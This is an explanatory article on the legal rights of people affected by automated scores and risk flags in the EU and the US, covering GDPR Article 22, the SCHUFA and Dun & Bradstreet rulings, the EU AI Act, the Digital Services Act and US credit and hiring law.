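The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, bars Meta from letting software alone reject an appeal against an account ban. Qualified staff must supervise such decisions. Users have much less protection in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most lawsuits over what they host or remove. All six platform cases in Stewart's collection failed because of Section 230, even though the challengers had full evidence of how the algorithms worked.

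No law covers every kind of risk flag. The broadest is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 bans decisions that significantly affect someone and are "based solely on automated processing". A gatekeeper can still make such a decision if it's necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses health data or other sensitive information.

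### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 looks easy to avoid when one company calculates a score and an employee of another acts on it, because each company can deny having made a solely automated decision. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, said that its clients made the actual decisions. It told OQ her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

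Her case became the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A German court had found that banks refuse loan applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions, even though the bank refuses the loan.

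The Court was worried that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

The Court didn't specify how closely a client has to follow a score before the score counts as a decision. One bank might refuse 98% of low scorers, while another reads the whole file and refuses half of them. The same score could then be a decision at the first bank but only advice at the second, and the agency may not know how closely each client follows it.

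### Notice and reasons

Under the GDPR, anyone who makes a solely automated decision must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information it sent her even suggested she was creditworthy.

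The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Austrian court's expert wanted her to have the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

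That is a counterfactual explanation, so the agency could pick one that suits it. But she has a separate right to see the personal data behind the score, which may give her better evidence.

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator for assessment, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access to information when disclosing it would compromise a trade secret, according to the Court's press release, reprinted by Lawyersweek.

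Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right to an explanation, one that also covers decisions a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. The gatekeeper must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. But the Act's preamble, as published by Springlex, limits the right to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and to cases where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The high-risk list leaves out platforms' account bans and software for detecting financial fraud.

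Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For uses such as hiring and credit, those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, so it's doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The Act also exempts systems already on the market by that date, unless their design changes significantly. A private lender that keeps an old scoring system could avoid Article 86 for years, while systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

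The Digital Services Act requires a platform to tell a banned user which rule it applied, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to complain. The platform doesn't have to do this for deceptive commercial spam sent in bulk.

In American law, the duty to explain a refusal depends on the market. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give its main reasons, either automatically or on request, whether a person or a program made the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who refuses credit, insurance or a job because of a consumer report to say so and name the company that supplied the report. Neither law was written for a doctor who refuses to prescribe a medicine because of a patient's Narx Score.

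California's privacy regulator has made broader rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses will have to notify people before using the technology for such decisions and, on request, explain how it produced its output, though they may leave out trade secrets.

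### Correction

The GDPR and the Fair Credit Reporting Act both let people see data about themselves and demand corrections. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR also gives people some rights to other evidence that should overturn a decision, such as disagreement between equally good models. Their argument is strongest when the data is wrong. It's harder to see how an applicant could demand a second model's results if the company never trained one.

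In the United States, a job applicant's right to correct an AI system's data may depend on whether the system's output counts as a consumer report. In January 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores how well candidates match a job. They argue that the company is a consumer reporting agency, like a firm that sells background checks. If they are right, employers would need an applicant's permission to obtain a report and have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to investigate disputes. The company denies the allegations.

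What the law requires of a vendor may depend on where its data comes from. A vendor that gathers information about applicants from outside sources looks much like a background-check company. One that only processes the employer's own application forms can argue that it supplies a tool and the employer makes the assessment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a broad view of the law in its 2024 guidance on algorithmic hiring scores, but withdrew it in May 2025.

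Even a win for the applicants would mainly help people whose data is wrong, because someone with an accurate file but a mistaken prediction would have little to correct.

### Human review

When a gatekeeper relies on a contract or consent to make a solely automated decision, the GDPR gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. In the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that a national law authorising such decisions must provide these rights too.

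Britain had the same rule until its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it. Since February 2026, organisations there may generally make solely automated decisions without fitting one of the three exceptions, as long as they inform the person and let them respond, obtain a human review and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The change matters most for a company like SCHUFA, which usually has no contract with the people it scores. In Germany it has to fit an exception before it can score them this way, while in Britain it would mainly have to provide the safeguards.

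The Digital Services Act gives platform users at least six months to complain about a ban, free of charge. If the platform rejects the complaint, users can go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body's decisions don't bind the platform, and small companies are exempt from both the complaint and dispute rules. Platforms could also comply with the Act by having staff supervise thousands of automated rejections without reading each case.

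California's rules are more specific about the reviewer. They don't apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Reviewers have caught more mistakes under similar conditions. Covered businesses must generally let people opt out of the technology or appeal to someone who can overturn its decision, with exceptions for some uses in hiring and education.

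In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower one that starts on January 1, 2027. The new law provides for an explanation, correction of wrong data and human review after an adverse decision. Federal law provides no general right to human review.

### Limits on how long a flag is kept

The GDPR forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary for the purpose they collected it for, and California's privacy law has a similar rule. Neither law sets a fixed time limit. The gatekeeper initially decides how long is necessary, and it can argue that an old flag still predicts something. People can complain, but only if they know about the flag.

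The rule still contributed to the Dutch tax authority's fine over its fraud database, though only after the database had run for more than six years. The Court of Justice relied on a different GDPR rule, which requires a lawful basis for using personal data, when it held that SCHUFA may not keep records of debt releases longer than the public register does. The time limit in that case came from the register, because the GDPR does not set one.

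A separate EU directive covers police databases and requires countries to set time limits for deleting data or for periodically reviewing whether to keep it. This is closer to review-or-lapse, but the directive doesn't require a flag to end if nobody does the review.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. But it doesn't stop platforms from banning users permanently under their own terms, so Meta's bans need no expiry date even in Europe.

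The law sets fixed time limits mostly for credit and criminal records. The AI Act and the new state rules give people rights to explanations and human review, but these rights don't make a flag expire. A gatekeeper could explain a ten-year-old flag, have someone review it, and keep using it.

### One score, one clerk, two legal systems

Suppose a lender buys credit scores from an agency. A clerk makes the final decision, but refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. One of the refused applicants asks what she can do.

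| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does the clerk's role matter? | Probably not, if the score plays a determining role | No, the main credit duties apply either way |
| Who has to explain? | The agency must explain how it produced the score | The lender must give its reasons and name the agency |
| Can she get a human review? | Yes, if the score counts as an automated decision | Federal law gives no general right |
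| What can she correct? | Her personal data | Inaccurate or incomplete entries |
| When does old information drop out? | When it's no longer necessary | After seven years for most bad entries |

The European applicant is more likely to find out how the score works, while the American has a firmer date for when an old debt record will expire. California's new rules would probably add little here because they exempt activities that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates.

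In the EU, the 98% refusal rate doesn't prove that the score determines the result. The score clearly does if the clerk barely looks at the files, but a careful clerk might check every file and agree with the score because it's usually right. To tell these cases apart, a court would need to know what the clerk read and whether she ever found evidence against the score. A lender shouldn't be able to escape Article 22 by having her approve a few low scorers at random.

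EU and US law differ more on hiring than on lending. The SCHUFA ruling covered only credit, but its reasoning should extend to a hiring score that an employer nearly always follows. In the United States, a job applicant may have no right to see or dispute the score unless it counts as a consumer report. She could still sue for discrimination, but that would not help her if the score were wrong but not discriminatory.

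### Security exemptions

People flagged as threats usually have the weakest rights. The GDPR doesn't apply to national security, and it lets EU countries restrict the rights it grants for purposes such as preventing crime. These restrictions must be necessary and proportionate. Where relevant, the law imposing them must also set storage periods and safeguards against abuse, and give people a right to be told about the restriction unless that would defeat its purpose.

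In the United States, the Privacy Act lets agencies exempt many law-enforcement and intelligence records from its rules on access and correction. People on the no-fly list therefore depend mainly on the government's own redress process and the courts. There are good reasons to withhold a source's name, but exempting a whole database also covers mistakes that would be harmless to disclose, such as a wrong date of birth.

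### Are these rights used and enforced?

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) points out that Article 22 had applied for more than five years before the Court of Justice first interpreted it. OQ complained to her regulator in October 2018, and the Court ruled in December 2023. CK won a final decision against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing it accepted the agency's existing explanation. More than five years later, she was still in court over a €10 phone contract. Few people would pursue a complaint for five years, though routine ones may go faster because both of these cases raised new legal questions.

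Some people use the GDPR to collect evidence. Uber drivers have requested their data to defend their rights at work, according to Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026). Workers who compare their files can find patterns that one person would miss.

Regulators have also started to examine how platforms handle appeals. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the Digital Services Act because users couldn't add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta, which owns both platforms, disagreed.

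A narrow definition can weaken a legal duty to give notice. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools and notify applicants, but only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Some of the others may not have used such tools. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit or notice is exempt or ignoring the law.

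### Changes under negotiation in Europe

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a weaker rule. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that national governments had dropped this change from an early compromise draft.

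The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the groups in the European Parliament had still been far from agreement two weeks before that. Nothing changes until the Parliament and the governments agree on a text, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

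The Commission's proposal would also let companies refuse or charge for access requests they consider abusive, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Some requests are meant only to harass a company or extract a settlement. But if the final text defines abuse loosely, companies could also refuse or charge people like the Uber drivers, who want their data to challenge a decision.
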